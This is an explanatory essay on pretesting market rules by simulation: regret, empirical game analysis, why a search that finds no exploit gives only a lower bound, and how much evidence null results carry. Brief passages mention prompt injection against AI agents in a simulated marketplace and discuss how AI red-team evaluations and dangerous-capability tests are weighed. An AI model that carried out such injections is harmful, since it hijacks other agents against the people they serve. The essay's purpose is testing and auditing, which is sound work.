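# Testing market rules by simulation when participants can search better than the designer

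## Market rules, simulated participants and search power

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who want different things and know things the rule-writer does not. Such a set of rules, called a mechanism, determines the outcome and payments from the bids, orders or reports that participants submit. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, traces the practical side of the field to the 1990s, when economists designed auctions for radio spectrum and reformed the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs. Economists have since designed rules for electricity generation, school places and the exchange of donated goods between food banks.

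The designer, who may be a regulator, an exchange or a platform, usually wants to test the rules before real money depends on them. One way is to run a pretest, in which artificial participants look for profit in a software copy of the market. A profitable strategy that the designer did not intend is called an exploit. A pretest may miss exploits because the real participants may search harder or more cleverly than the artificial ones did.

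### Two auctions and a formula

In an example auction, three people bid for one item, which is worth $40 to Ana, $30 to Ben and $20 to Cleo. Each submits one sealed bid in whole dollars, the highest bid wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

Suppose that all three bid what the item is worth to them. Under the first-price rule, Ana wins, pays her full value of $40, and gains nothing. If she had bid $31, she would still have won and would have gained $9. A bid of $32 would have gained her $8, and a bid of $30 would have tied with Ben's and gained her $5 on average. So $31 is her best response, the strategy that earns her the most given the others' strategies. Switching from $40 to $31 while Ben and Cleo keep their bids is a deviation. A participant's regret is the most she could gain by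 deviating, so Ana's regret is $9. Ben and Cleo have zero regret because neither could win without paying more than the item is worth to them.

In general, with u_i for the payoff of participant i:

regret of i = max over all strategies s of u_i(s, others) − u_i(current play)

In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) define regret this way and take the largest regret of any participant as the regret of the whole situation. When that number is zero, nobody can gain by deviating alone, and the situation is a Nash equilibrium. Bids of $31, $30 and $20 form one here. Under the second-price rule, the truthful bids are already an equilibrium. Ana wins, pays Ben's bid of $30 and keeps $10, and no other bid would earn her more. Truthful bidding is safe under that rule whatever the others do, because Ana's bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays.

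A strategy is normally a complete plan for what a participant does given what she knows, such as "bid two-thirds of my value", rather than a single number. Ana will not know the other bids, so payoffs are averages. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2024) points out that a first-price model in which everybody knows everybody's values misses much of the reasoning in such an auction.

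Suppose that both of Ana's rivals follow that plan, that bids may be any amount, and that each rival's value is independently and equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $60. Their bids are then spread evenly between $0 and $40. A bid of b beats both with probability (b/40)², so Ana expects to earn (40 − b)(b/40)². Calculus shows that her expected earnings peak at about $5.93, when she bids $26.67, two-thirds of her own value. This is the maximum over every bid she could make, including those nobody tried. A bid of $30 would earn about $5.63, a regret of 30 cents.

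Even a perfect measurement of regret would miss what participants could gain by acting together, because regret concerns one participant at a time. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a British market for reserves, the generating capacity that a grid operator pays to keep ready for sudden outages. No generator could gain more than £0.08 million a day by raising its reserve price alone, but when all 66 raised their prices together, their joint profit rose by £9.05 million a day.

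### Why designers simulate

Few important markets are simple enough to solve with a line of calculus. Canada's 2023 auction of spectrum in the 3800 MHz band ran for 98 rounds over 21 business days, awarded 4,099 licences to 20 bidders and raised about 2.16 billion Canadian dollars. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from the bidding record. It was a clock auction, in which the auctioneer posts prices each round, bidders state how many licences they want in each region, and prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply. Two neighbouring licences may be worth far more together than apart, so bidders have to consider bundles, and the number of possible bundles grows rapidly with the number of licences. The number of possible histories also grows with each round. If there are B possible bids in each of r rounds, there are on the order of B^r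 histories.

The rulebooks for such auctions can exceed 50 pages, and d'Eon and colleagues observe that they usually change from one sale to the next. Canada changed its bidding activity rule between two sales and added a cap on holdings between two others. Sales are years apart, so past data help little. Theorists have had to simplify the problem to solve it. For one format, Riedel and Wolfstetter proved in 2006 that in equilibrium bidders can end the auction in the first round, but the proof assumes a single product, infinitesimal price steps and bidders who know each other's values.

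Electricity markets are hard for a different reason. The operator turns bids into prices by solving an optimisation problem constrained by the grid's physical limits, and a small change in one bid can shift output to a generator elsewhere. The bids are also elaborate. In the test market used in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026), each generator submits a ten-step price curve for each of the day's 96 periods.

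A simulator can easily run market rules that nobody can solve on paper, such as odd tie-breaking rules and activity rules. Wellman and colleagues call a game model whose payoffs come from simulation an empirical game. They list how it differs from the real situation: the simulator only approximates the market, the payoffs contain sampling noise, and the model typically includes only some of the strategies participants could use.

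### What a pretest yields

A pretest gives the designer a set of strategies that the artificial participants settled on, the market outcomes those strategies produce (revenue, total value to the bidders, length of the auction, unsold licences), and an estimate of how much anyone could still gain by deviating.

d'Eon and colleagues used all three to study one detail of clock auctions. When two bidders ask at the same moment to give up licences and the auctioneer cannot grant both requests in full, she can process one bidder's whole request first, or take the individual licences in random order. In small games with two bidders, each unsure of the other's values, learning agents made the licence-by-licence rule look better for revenue: it could produce longer auctions and higher revenue, at some cost in total value. The researchers then replaced the learning agents with straightforward bidders,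 who in each round ask for whatever bundle looks best at current prices. The ranking on revenue reversed. It also reversed when they kept the learning agents and added a third bidder and one more licence. A designer who had run only one of these simulations would have had a clear answer and no warning that it depended on the set-up.

Simulations with straightforward bidders can still be useful. Jalili Shani and colleagues assumed straightforward bidding throughout, on the grounds that nobody can compute the equilibrium of a realistic spectrum auction. Their simulation of the Canadian sale closely matched the actual allocation but underestimated revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. However, bidders that follow a fixed strategy do not look for exploits, so this kind of simulation does not test whether participants could exploit the rules.

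What a search can bring up, and what it can miss, both appear in another of the markets that Pan and colleagues simulated. A local grid operator pays battery owners to adjust their charging when a line is overloaded, and pays each accepted offer at its own price, subject to a price floor. The learning agents discovered that by planning to charge at the wrong times they could overload the line themselves, and so create the problem that the operator would pay them to relieve. With 24 battery owners, the share of periods in which the operator had to buy help rose from 5.0 to 18.7 per cent. That is an exploit in the full sense, and a designer would be glad to learn of it before launch. (A monitor that excluded such charging from the baseline largely removed it.)

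The same agents kept their prices close to the floor, although in two of the configurations a single owner would have earned more by asking for about 3.2 times the floor than by staying at it. A slightly higher price loses business to cheaper rivals, so profit falls at first and recovers only at much higher prices. Agents that learn by small steps toward higher profit lower their prices again when profit falls. Pan and colleagues found the better price by checking a range of prices directly.

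### Four sources of search power

Search power is the ability to find good strategies. It has four sources: computing budget, algorithm, knowledge, and time after launch. The battery market shows that it depends on more than computing budget.

Computing budget is one form of search power. *PowerMarketJax* can run 1,024 copies of a 1,200-participant market in parallel, at more than 27,000 steps a second. A large budget can substitute for insight. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulated market, built by Aldridge, in which AI shopping agents compete for ten products. One agent did worse under the mechanism than it would have under random assignment, but a blind search through 200,000 alternative reports found a false one that left it better off.

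How well a simulated participant searches within a given computing budget depends on its learning algorithm. d'Eon and colleagues gave two algorithms eight hours each on their three-bidder games. One was a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, which compares the actions a bidder took with those she could have taken. Wherever the researchers could check its result, the regrets of all bidders summed to at most 0.03. The other, proximal policy optimisation, trains a neural network by small adjustments, and almost all of its checked runs had a summed regret above 3. A programming detail can matter as much. Xu and colleagues kept the learning algorithm and the training fixed and changed only how the network's output was converted into a legal price curve. Under three common encodings, the artificial generator's profit settled 31 to 33 per cent below the best attainable; under their own,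 it came within about 3 per cent. The common encodings also fixed the width of each step, which the new one leaves free, so some of the difference may come from a narrower choice of bids. Profits under the common encodings had still levelled off, so an observer could easily have mistaken them for the best the generator could do.

Participants most often have the advantage in knowledge. A generating company knows its own plant and a bidder knows her own values, while the designer has to guess at both. The US Federal Communications Commission ran simulations to validate its 2016–17 incentive auction, in which television stations could sell their broadcast rights. According to *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017), these simulations explored "a very narrow set of answers" about which stations would take part. Participants may also know of moves missing from the designer's model.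 For example, a search over prices would not find fake credentials or prompt injection, which is text planted so that a language model will treat it as an instruction. Both are included in the experiments in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI assistants deal with businesses' AI agents.

Participants can keep searching after the market opens and the pretest ends, so they get most of the benefit of that time. An electricity market that clears every half hour gives them 17,520 trials a year, with real rivals and real prices. Participants in some other markets get almost no such trials. As Li notes, some people go through a school-choice system or a high-stakes auction exactly once and cannot learn from experience.

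A participant can therefore be ahead of the designer in one respect and far behind in another. Most stations in the incentive auction lacked the computing power to check whether the Commission's algorithms were running as intended, since this meant solving a colouring problem on a network of up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million interference constraints. Yet each station knew better than the Commission what its licence was worth. A small battery owner may have only a laptop while the designer has a rack of processors, but the owner may also have a year of half-hourly results that no pretest contained. Capable AI systems mostly help a participant with computing and algorithms, and they make it easier to learn from results after launch. In 2024, d'Eon and colleagues expected bidders to have no near-term interest in letting "superhuman" programs bid unsupervised in auctions of this size. Even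 if that is right, it may not reassure the designer much, because a company can use software to search for a strategy and have its staff place the bids.

### From "found none" to "none will find one"

Regret is the largest gain available from any strategy, but a pretest covers only the strategies that the designer's agents tried. Apart from sampling noise, the gain it finds is therefore a lower bound on regret within the model. For example, finding a gain of $9 shows that regret is at least $9, but finding no gain doesn't rule out regret of any size.

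Xu and colleagues took more care over this than most. They trained ten generators together on a standard test grid, then froze nine, retrained the tenth to exploit them, and repeated this for each generator in turn. The largest gain was 1.27 per cent of the generator's profit, and they recorded a gain of zero for six of the ten. But their table shows that in all six cases the retrained generator earned less than the strategy it was supposed to beat, in one case by 2.7 per cent, more than twice the largest gain found anywhere. The market may well be close to equilibrium, but the six zeros are weak evidence for it, because in those cases the search failed to match a strategy already known to exist.

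A designer does not strictly need regret to be zero, because an exploit that nobody finds does no harm. But the designer's agents do need to find any profitable strategy that real participants will find with their own budgets, algorithms, knowledge and time. If the agents search at least as well as the participants in all four respects, and the simulator is faithful, then the agents' failure to find a profitable deviation is some evidence that no participant will find one. If participants search better in even one respect, that conclusion needs a further argument, which a larger simulation may not provide.

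A designer can supplement simulation in three ways. First, she can choose rules under which truthful reporting is proven to be always at least as good as any other strategy, so participants gain nothing by searching. She needs an actual proof, because Li recounts that the medical clearinghouse and Google's advertising auction were both once advertised as having this property when they did not, apparently by honest mistake. Second, without such a proof, she can sometimes compute an upper bound on regret that covers every strategy in the model, including those the simulation didn't try. Third, she can watch the market after launch, halt it and change its rules. She doesn't need to know the exploit in advance to do this, but she does need to notice it in time.

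## How a pretest looks for profitable deviations

Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which studies games through simulated payoffs, gives a designer a systematic way to look for deviations. The tester starts with a few strategies, such as "bid your value" and "bid two-thirds of your value". She simulates every combination of them and enters the average payoffs in a table, which is the empirical game. She then solves this small game by finding an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by switching to another strategy in the table. Next she holds all participants but one to that equilibrium and searches outside the table for a strategy that would earn the remaining participant more. If she finds one, she adds it, simulates the new combinations and solves the larger game. She stops when she finds nothing better.

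In early studies, people wrote all the strategies by hand. Wellman and colleagues describe work at IBM around 2002 that covered pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents but only three strategies. Later researchers automated the search, first with genetic algorithms and then with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) gives a game small enough to work through by hand. Two players each choose strategy A, B or C, and whatever one player wins, the other loses. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

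| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the tester starts with A alone. Against A, strategy B earns 0.1 and C earns 3, so she adds C. In the game that contains only A and C, both players choose C, and neither gains by going back to A, so regret within that game is zero. But she then searches outside that game and finds that B earns 2 against C, so she adds B. Both players now choose B, because A would lose 0.1 against it and C would lose 2. No strategies remain to add, so this is an equilibrium of the whole game.

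The result can depend on which opponent the tester sets the search to beat. The double oracle method, used above, searches for a best response to the current equilibrium. She could instead search for a best response to an even mixture of all the strategies found so far. After A and C, the best response to that mixture is C, which earns 1.5 on average while B earns 1.05. If she stops because the search returned a strategy she already has, she never finds B. With the double oracle method, though, a new strategy may fit the current equilibrium too closely and do badly against anything else.

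The table grows quickly. Five participants with ten strategies each produce 100,000 combinations, or 2,002 if the participants are interchangeable, and the tester has to simulate each combination often enough to average out the noise. She therefore has to keep the table small, so the value of the pretest depends largely on the search step.

### Why the result is a lower bound

Let T be the set of strategies the tester has tried and S the set of all strategies the rules allow. For participant i,

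gain found = max over s in T of u_i(s, others) − u_i(current play)

True regret is the same expression with S in place of T. Every strategy in T is also in S, so the maximum over T cannot exceed the maximum over S. The two are equal only if T contains a best response. If current play stays the same, trying more strategies can raise the gain found but never lower it.

The regret a tester measures can be far below the true regret, even in a simple auction. Suppose that bids can include cents in the second-price auction where Ana, Ben and Cleo bid their values of $40, $30 and $20. A mistake in the rounding code credits the winner with an extra $5 whenever the winning bid is strictly between $37.20 and $37.30. The tester tries every whole-dollar bid for Ana. If she bids $31 or more, she wins, pays Ben's $30 and gains $10, just as she does when she bids truthfully. If she bids $30 she ties, and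 if she bids less she loses. The tester therefore records a regret of 0. But if Ana bid $37.25, she would win at the same price, collect the credit and gain $15, so her true regret is $5.

A finer grid may not help. Steps of ten cents land on both edges of the window but never inside it, while steps of five cents happen to hit $37.25. Random bids between $0 and $60 fall in the window about once in 600 tries, so a computer can easily find it that way. If the fault required bids on three items to fall in such windows at once, random search would take 216 million tries on average. A participant who had read the rounding code or noticed an odd credit on an old invoice would not need to search.

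Simulated payoffs are noisy because they are averages over random runs. Among a thousand useless deviations, some will look profitable by luck, and a search for the largest gain will pick those. The tester can correct for this by running the chosen deviation again on fresh random draws. If the gain persists, that is good evidence of a real opportunity, at least inside the simulator.

Testers who cannot compute a true best response sometimes pool the strategies found by several search methods and measure regret within that pool. Wang and colleagues found that a situation with high regret in the full game could have low regret in the pool. Pooling enlarges the set of strategies tested, but that set still omits some that participants could use.

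### Following the slope

Some researchers have a computer design the auction as well as test it. In RegretNet, a system by Dütting and colleagues, a neural network serves as the auction. It takes every bidder's bid on every item and outputs the chance that each bidder gets each item and the amount each one pays. It is trained to raise revenue while leaving bidders no reason to lie about their values.

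*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program searches for profitable lies. For a bidder with a given true value, it starts with a false report and calculates how slightly raising or lowering that report would change the bidder's payoff. It moves the report in the direction that raises the payoff and repeats, a method called gradient ascent. The estimated regret is the payoff from the final report minus the payoff from reporting the true value. An outer loop adjusts the auction to raise revenue and reduce the estimated regret, with a penalty that grows as long as any estimated regret remains.

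Gradient ascent stops at a peak, which may not be the highest one. The battery owners who never reached the price at 3.2 times the floor were stuck for this reason. In the rounding example it would not move at all, since Ana's payoff is flat on both sides of the window and nothing about a bid of $37 hints that $37.25 is better. (RegretNet's auctions are smooth functions of the bids, so they are unlikely to contain a window with such sharp edges, but they can still have several peaks.)

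A missed lie does more harm here than in an ordinary pretest, because the outer loop removes only the lies that the inner loop finds. A better search could still find profitable lies in the finished auction, even if this one finds none. Ivanov and colleagues partly address the problem by taking the false reports that work best against one trained auction and trying them on another. They also let the designer set a regret budget as a percentage of revenue, and find that their network, RegretFormer, yields more revenue than RegretNet with the same budget. However, the budget limits only estimated regret averaged over many sampled auctions, so a lie that gains $5 in one auction out of a thousand adds just half a cent to the average.

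When several participants learn at once by following their gradients, their strategies may never settle. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the first wins xy from the second. In equilibrium both pick zero, but players who follow their gradients circle around zero indefinitely, because the second has to relearn the right response each time x changes sign. Martin and Sandholm get better results by keeping several candidate responses ready, or by training a network that maps any situation to a response. A tester who only wants to measure regret can avoid the problem by holding every strategy fixed except that of the participant whose deviations she is looking for.

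### Poker bots and a learned opponent

Poker researchers have used frozen opponents for years. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, so nobody can compute a poker bot's worst-case opponent exactly. In 2016 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling proposed local best response, a substitute that takes much less computation. It uses the bot's strategy to work out which cards the bot is likely to hold, looks only a short way ahead, and values the position as if the bot would call every later bet. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that this crude search exploited a surprising number of winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Their wins over the other entrants had not revealed this weakness.

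When local best response failed to exploit a bot, however, nobody could tell whether the bot was sound or the search too weak. Timbers and colleagues tested the search on three deliberately bad players whose exploitability they could calculate, in a version of no-limit hold'em with four betting options. It found over 99 per cent of the available winnings against a player who always folds and a player who always calls, but only 65 per cent against a player who acts at random. Exploiting random play fully requires planning several steps ahead, which local best response does not do. Since it misses about a third of the winnings against a player with no skill, a small gain against a competent bot is little evidence of how exploitable that bot is. Local best response also did better in some tests when it could only fold or call than when it could raise as well. Adding options never lowers the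 true maximum, but it can worsen the result of a search that doesn't look far ahead.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rule of thumb with learning. They freeze one agent and train a neural network to estimate how good each position is against that agent and which moves look promising. A tree search uses these estimates to play out possible continuations, and the network is trained on the results. The search draws hidden cards with the exact probabilities implied by the frozen agent's strategy. A tester can do this because it has access to that strategy, whereas real participants would have to infer the others' strategies from what they observe.

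The researchers checked the method on two games small enough for exact calculation, Liar's Dice and the toy poker game Leduc. With a neural network, it found between 86 and 97 per cent of the true figure. In the larger hold'em game, it found 99 per cent against the random player but only 69 per cent against the player who always calls, where the rule of thumb in local best response was exactly right. Neither search was better against every opponent. Since both give lower bounds, a tester can run both and keep the larger result.

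They also showed that ordinary good play is a poor test. In Leduc, a program very close to equilibrium beat a weak learned agent but won only about 30 per cent of what a worst-case opponent could have won. An equilibrium strategy protects the player who uses it but is not designed to exploit other players' mistakes. A pretest whose participants are competent but don't try to exploit weaknesses would likewise underestimate how much an exploitative participant could gain.

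For a harder case, Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by playing itself, and ran the search against it. In Go, the search learned to beat AlphaZero reliably, although learning took longer when AlphaZero had more time to compute its moves. The search won by playing on until the board was nearly full. AlphaZero then passed because it rated its position as won, and the scoring software gave the game to its opponent. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted a win for AlphaZero. Like Ana's $5, the win came from a difference between the intended rule and the rule in the code.

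In chess the search beat a version of AlphaZero that had trained on 50,000 batches of data, but no version that had trained on 100,000 or more. It ran for a day, with 64 specialised processors playing games and four more learning from them. The later versions probably still had weaknesses, since even the full agent could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the search failed because it started from random play and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from. A learning agent could miss a market exploit for the same reason if the exploit becomes profitable only after a long sequence of correct moves.

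Learned search is a poor choice where a best response can be calculated exactly. In Leduc poker, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds, while learning a best response took 150 seconds.

### Clock auctions small enough to check

d'Eon and colleagues took the opposite course with their clock auctions and shrank the game until they could check every deviation. Their basic version had two bidders, one full licence and four partial licences with 60 per cent of the bandwidth each, and it began partway through the auction. Each bidder had between one and seven possible sets of values. The main learning algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, chose actions in proportion to how much better each would have done so far. During training the opponents made a random move 1 per cent of the time, to discourage equilibria that depend on perfect coordination.

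After training, the researchers replaced each learned strategy with its most probable action at every decision point. This let them search the whole game tree for each bidder's best response, so the regrets for these games are exact. Of 1,000 training runs with the two algorithms, 904 ended with a regret of zero for both bidders. Another 72 ended with a summed regret of at most 0.1, and the researchers discarded the other 24. They ran the same check on straightforward bidders in the games with seven sets of values and found summed regrets from 0.18 to 3.10, so those bidders could have gained by deviating.

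The basic games had at most about 700 distinguishable situations. With a third bidder and another partial licence there were 8,000 to 40,000, and the check often failed to finish. It finished within an hour for only 46 of the 100 runs of counterfactual regret minimisation, and regret was exactly zero in 36 of those. The low regrets in the checked runs are encouraging, but the other 54 runs may differ, and the comparison of auction outcomes includes all 100.

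The exact check also showed that proximal policy optimisation failed in the three-bidder games. d'Eon and colleagues had tried 60 configurations of the algorithm on small games and kept the best, which always reached a summed regret below 0.1 in those games. A search method may therefore work wherever a tester can verify it and still fail in the larger market she cares about.

Even when the measured gain from deviating is exactly zero, the result covers only the strategies in the model. Real spectrum auctions last tens or hundreds of rounds, and d'Eon and colleagues advise modelling no more than ten. They also warn against restricting bidders to packages they want, because some known auctions have no equilibrium in which bidders bid only on those packages. Simplifying can create opportunities that would not exist in the real auction, too. When the researchers put an artificial limit on the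 number of rounds, with a heavy penalty for everyone if the auction reached it, weak bidders could threaten to bid up to the limit and force a stronger rival to give up a licence.

### Retraining one generator at a time

Checking every possible deviation is not feasible for ten generators on a grid, so Xu and colleagues used learned search. They retrained each generator in turn while holding the other nine fixed. They compared its old and new strategies on the same samples of demand, so that differences in demand could not affect the comparison. Retraining raised profit for four generators, by 0.016, 0.32, 0.44 and 1.266 per cent. The largest gain was about $2,500 a day on a profit of $201,000. The mean gain across all ten generators was about 0.20 per cent, counting the other six as zero.

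Entering zero for a failed retraining is legitimate because a generator can always keep its old strategy. But the mean of the actual changes in profit, including the six losses, is about −0.11 per cent.

The figures support the claim that the market was not exactly in equilibrium, because one generator could gain at least 1.266 per cent. They also suggest that participants who used the same learning algorithm and encoding of bids, with a similar amount of training, would find little to gain. This makes it less likely that the simulated prices are just a product of unfinished training.

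Xu and colleagues go further, describing the six generators as unable to find a better strategy and the outcome as an approximate equilibrium. Both claims require an upper bound on regret, but the retraining gives only a lower bound. Their own single-generator test is a reason for caution, because the same algorithm and encoding ended 3.26 per cent below the best attainable profit in one comparison and 4.25 per cent below it in another. A search that falls short by 3.26 per cent would miss a deviation worth 3 per cent, which is more than twice the largest gain they report. The single-generator market was simpler than the full grid, where the shortfall could be smaller or larger.

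The retrained generator could change only its price curve, so the test would not cover a generator that misreported how quickly its plant could change output.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that when a designer compares market rules in this simulation, differences in outcomes will come mainly from the rules. This is plausible for large differences, but retraining just one generator changed the total profit of all ten generators by as much as 1.17 per cent. A designer who found a 1 per cent difference in total profit between two sets of rules therefore could not safely attribute it to the rules.

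## What a search that finds nothing is worth as evidence

A pretest that finds no profitable deviation puts no upper limit on regret, but it can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how often the search would have found an exploit if there had been one. Let q1 be that probability, and let q0 be the probability of a false alarm when the rules contain no exploit. A null result, in which the search reports nothing, has probability 1 − q1 if an exploit exists and 1 − q0 if none does. By Bayes' rule,

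odds of an exploit after a null result = odds before × (1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

The odds that an exploit exists are the probability that one does divided by the probability that none does. Suppose a search finds nine in ten exploits and never raises a false alarm. A null result then multiplies the odds by 0.1, so a designer who started at 50 per cent, or odds of 1, ends at about 9 per cent. If the search finds only one exploit in twenty, the same null result multiplies the odds by 0.95, and she ends at about 49 per cent.

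Reruns on fresh random draws weed out most false alarms, so the examples below set q0 to zero unless they give another figure.

### Easy and hard exploits

Most searches find some exploits easily and others rarely, so a single value of q1 can mislead. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her rules contain an easy exploit, which her test agents would find with probability 0.8. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rules contain a hard exploit, which her agents would find with probability 0.05 but a stronger searcher would find reliably. The remaining 50 per cent is the chance that there is no exploit.

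After one null result, she multiplies each share by the probability of a null result in that case. This gives 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the easy exploit, 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 for the hard one and 0.50 for no exploit. These add up to 0.75, so she divides each by 0.75 to get the new shares.

| | Before the search | After one null result | After ten independent null results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy exploit | 30% | 8% | almost 0% |
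| Hard exploit | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| No exploit | 50% | 67% | 81% |

The first null result makes a hard exploit more likely, because it is strong evidence against an easy exploit and almost none against a hard one. Ten null results nearly rule out an easy exploit but leave a 19 per cent chance of a hard one. The designer would need 40 null results to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Those figures assume that every search has an independent one-in-twenty chance of finding the hard exploit, which is rarely true of repeated runs of the same agent. At the other extreme, the agent finds the same one in twenty hard exploits on every run and always misses the rest, and any easy exploit it misses once it also misses every time. Further runs then add no evidence, and the shares stay at 8, 25 and 67 per cent however often she runs it. Most repeats fall somewhere in between. For example, new random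 seeds would probably not have led the learning agents in Pan and colleagues' battery market to the higher price they missed.

The starting probabilities in this calculation are a matter of judgement, which some designers will dislike. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends using judgement when nobody has yet observed the event. Starting probabilities meant to express ignorance can then lead to conflicting conclusions, and deliberately cautious ones can backfire when they are used in later decisions.

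### The rule of three

A designer who would rather not state prior probabilities can use the rule of three, which doctors know from drug trials. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. An event with probability p in each trial has probability (1 − p)^n of never occurring in n trials. That falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later repeated it for surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in their operations.

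The trials must be independent, the event must be equally likely in each, and the trials must resemble the cases the tester wants to apply the result to. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that the sample should be larger than 30, and recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. A market tester should check the same thing, because a simulator that records only trading profit will miss an exploit whose gains come from elsewhere.

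The rounding fault from the last section rewards bids between $37.20 and $37.30. If a tester tries 1,000 random bids between $0 and $60, there is a 19 per cent chance that all of them miss this window. If they all miss, the rule lets her conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.3 per cent of such bids are profitable. This is correct, since the true share is one in 600, or 0.17 per cent, but the exploit still exists. The rule puts an upper limit on the share of random bids that are profitable. It doesn't give the probability that a profitable bid exists or the amount that such a bid would earn.

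Bukkapatnam and Karuturi develop the same reasoning into a formal test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. The tester picks a success rate in advance and asks whether her results justify the claim that the true rate is lower. For a rate of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of error, she needs 299 trials without a success. A version that checks the results as they arrive needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. To rule out several kinds of exploit at once, she has to divide the permitted risk of error among them, so ten kinds require 528 trials each instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations of AI systems and concluded that several well-known negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

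### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the most a clean result can be worth as evidence. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research arm. It concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output, but the arithmetic also applies to markets if a trial is an attempt to profit and a harm is a profitable deviation. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds under a fixed testing budget.

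The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is a smaller, acceptable fraction r of p. After n clean trials,

odds of the higher rate after = odds before × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, contains 520 prompts. If n is 520 and r is one half, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14 when p is 1 per cent. When p is 0.1 per cent, it cuts them by only 23 per cent, which is hardly any evidence. The number of clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold rises from 458 when p is 1 per cent to 4,602 when it is 0.1 per cent and 460,514 when it is one in 100,000.

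Every testing budget therefore has a threshold rate, and a clean result cannot meet the chosen standard of evidence for harms rarer than that. With 100,000 trials and a standard that requires only that the odds halve, the threshold is about 1.4 in 100,000. Random search would hit the three-bid version of the rounding fault once in 216 million tries, which is far below the threshold. These figures are for distinguishing a harm rate from half that rate. A designer who wants to know whether any exploit exists compares the harm rate p with zero, and needs about half as many trials. For a tenfold reduction in the odds at a harm rate of 1 per cent, that means 230 trials instead of 458.

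Kaur ties the standard of evidence to the harm a mistake would do. If launching a flawed system does L times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the designer should launch only when the odds of a flaw are at most 1/L. Suppose L is 100 for the designer in the example with easy and hard exploits, who started with even odds. Ten independent null results leave her odds at 0.24, above the limit of 0.01, so she should wait. She would need 72 such results before launching.

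Kaur's main formulas and sample sizes are correct, but some of the statements around them are not:

- The abstract presents a clean result as outweighing a single reproduced failure when harm is common. At a rate of 1 per cent, 520 trials should produce about 5.2 harms under the higher rate and 2.6 under the lower one. A single harm is fewer than either, so it also favours the lower rate, and the two results being compared point the same way. Kaur acknowledges the change of direction later in the paper. The claim holds as stated only for rates between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent.
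- Kaur gives the weight of a reproduced failure as one divided by the false-alarm rate. It should be q1 divided by the false-alarm rate.
- Kaur also claims that a null result is almost no evidence about whether a model can produce a harm at all, however many trials there are. But Kaur's own table gives a model with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent only a 0.7 per cent chance of passing 5,000 trials.
- A caption describes two null results as differing in evidence by two orders of magnitude, when one cuts the odds ninefold and the other nearly eightfold.

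None of these slips affects the evidential ceiling itself.

### Why a long campaign can be a single trial

Trials are easy to overcount. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, basing each on the last reply, Kaur counts one trial because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. A learning agent that trains on a million simulated auctions has likewise completed one search. By this count, Xu and colleagues' retraining amounts to one trial per generator.

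Even loosely related trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Kaur estimates the loss with a standard correction from survey statistics, which is an approximation here. By this estimate, ten prompts from the same template whose results have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much evidence as five independent prompts.

One trial can still be strong evidence. If a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones, its failure cuts the odds that a system is unsafe ninefold. Finding no harm in 520 prompts, at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, cuts them much less. A campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of both is worthless as a test, because it is equally likely to fail whether the system is safe or unsafe.

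In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) found a way to use the individual observations from an adaptive search as evidence. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets, case by case, that the system will perform below a set standard on some group of inputs. She may use everything she has learned so far to choose the next bet. If no failing group exists, her stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. A stake of 20 is therefore valid evidence that a failing group exists, whenever she decides to stop.

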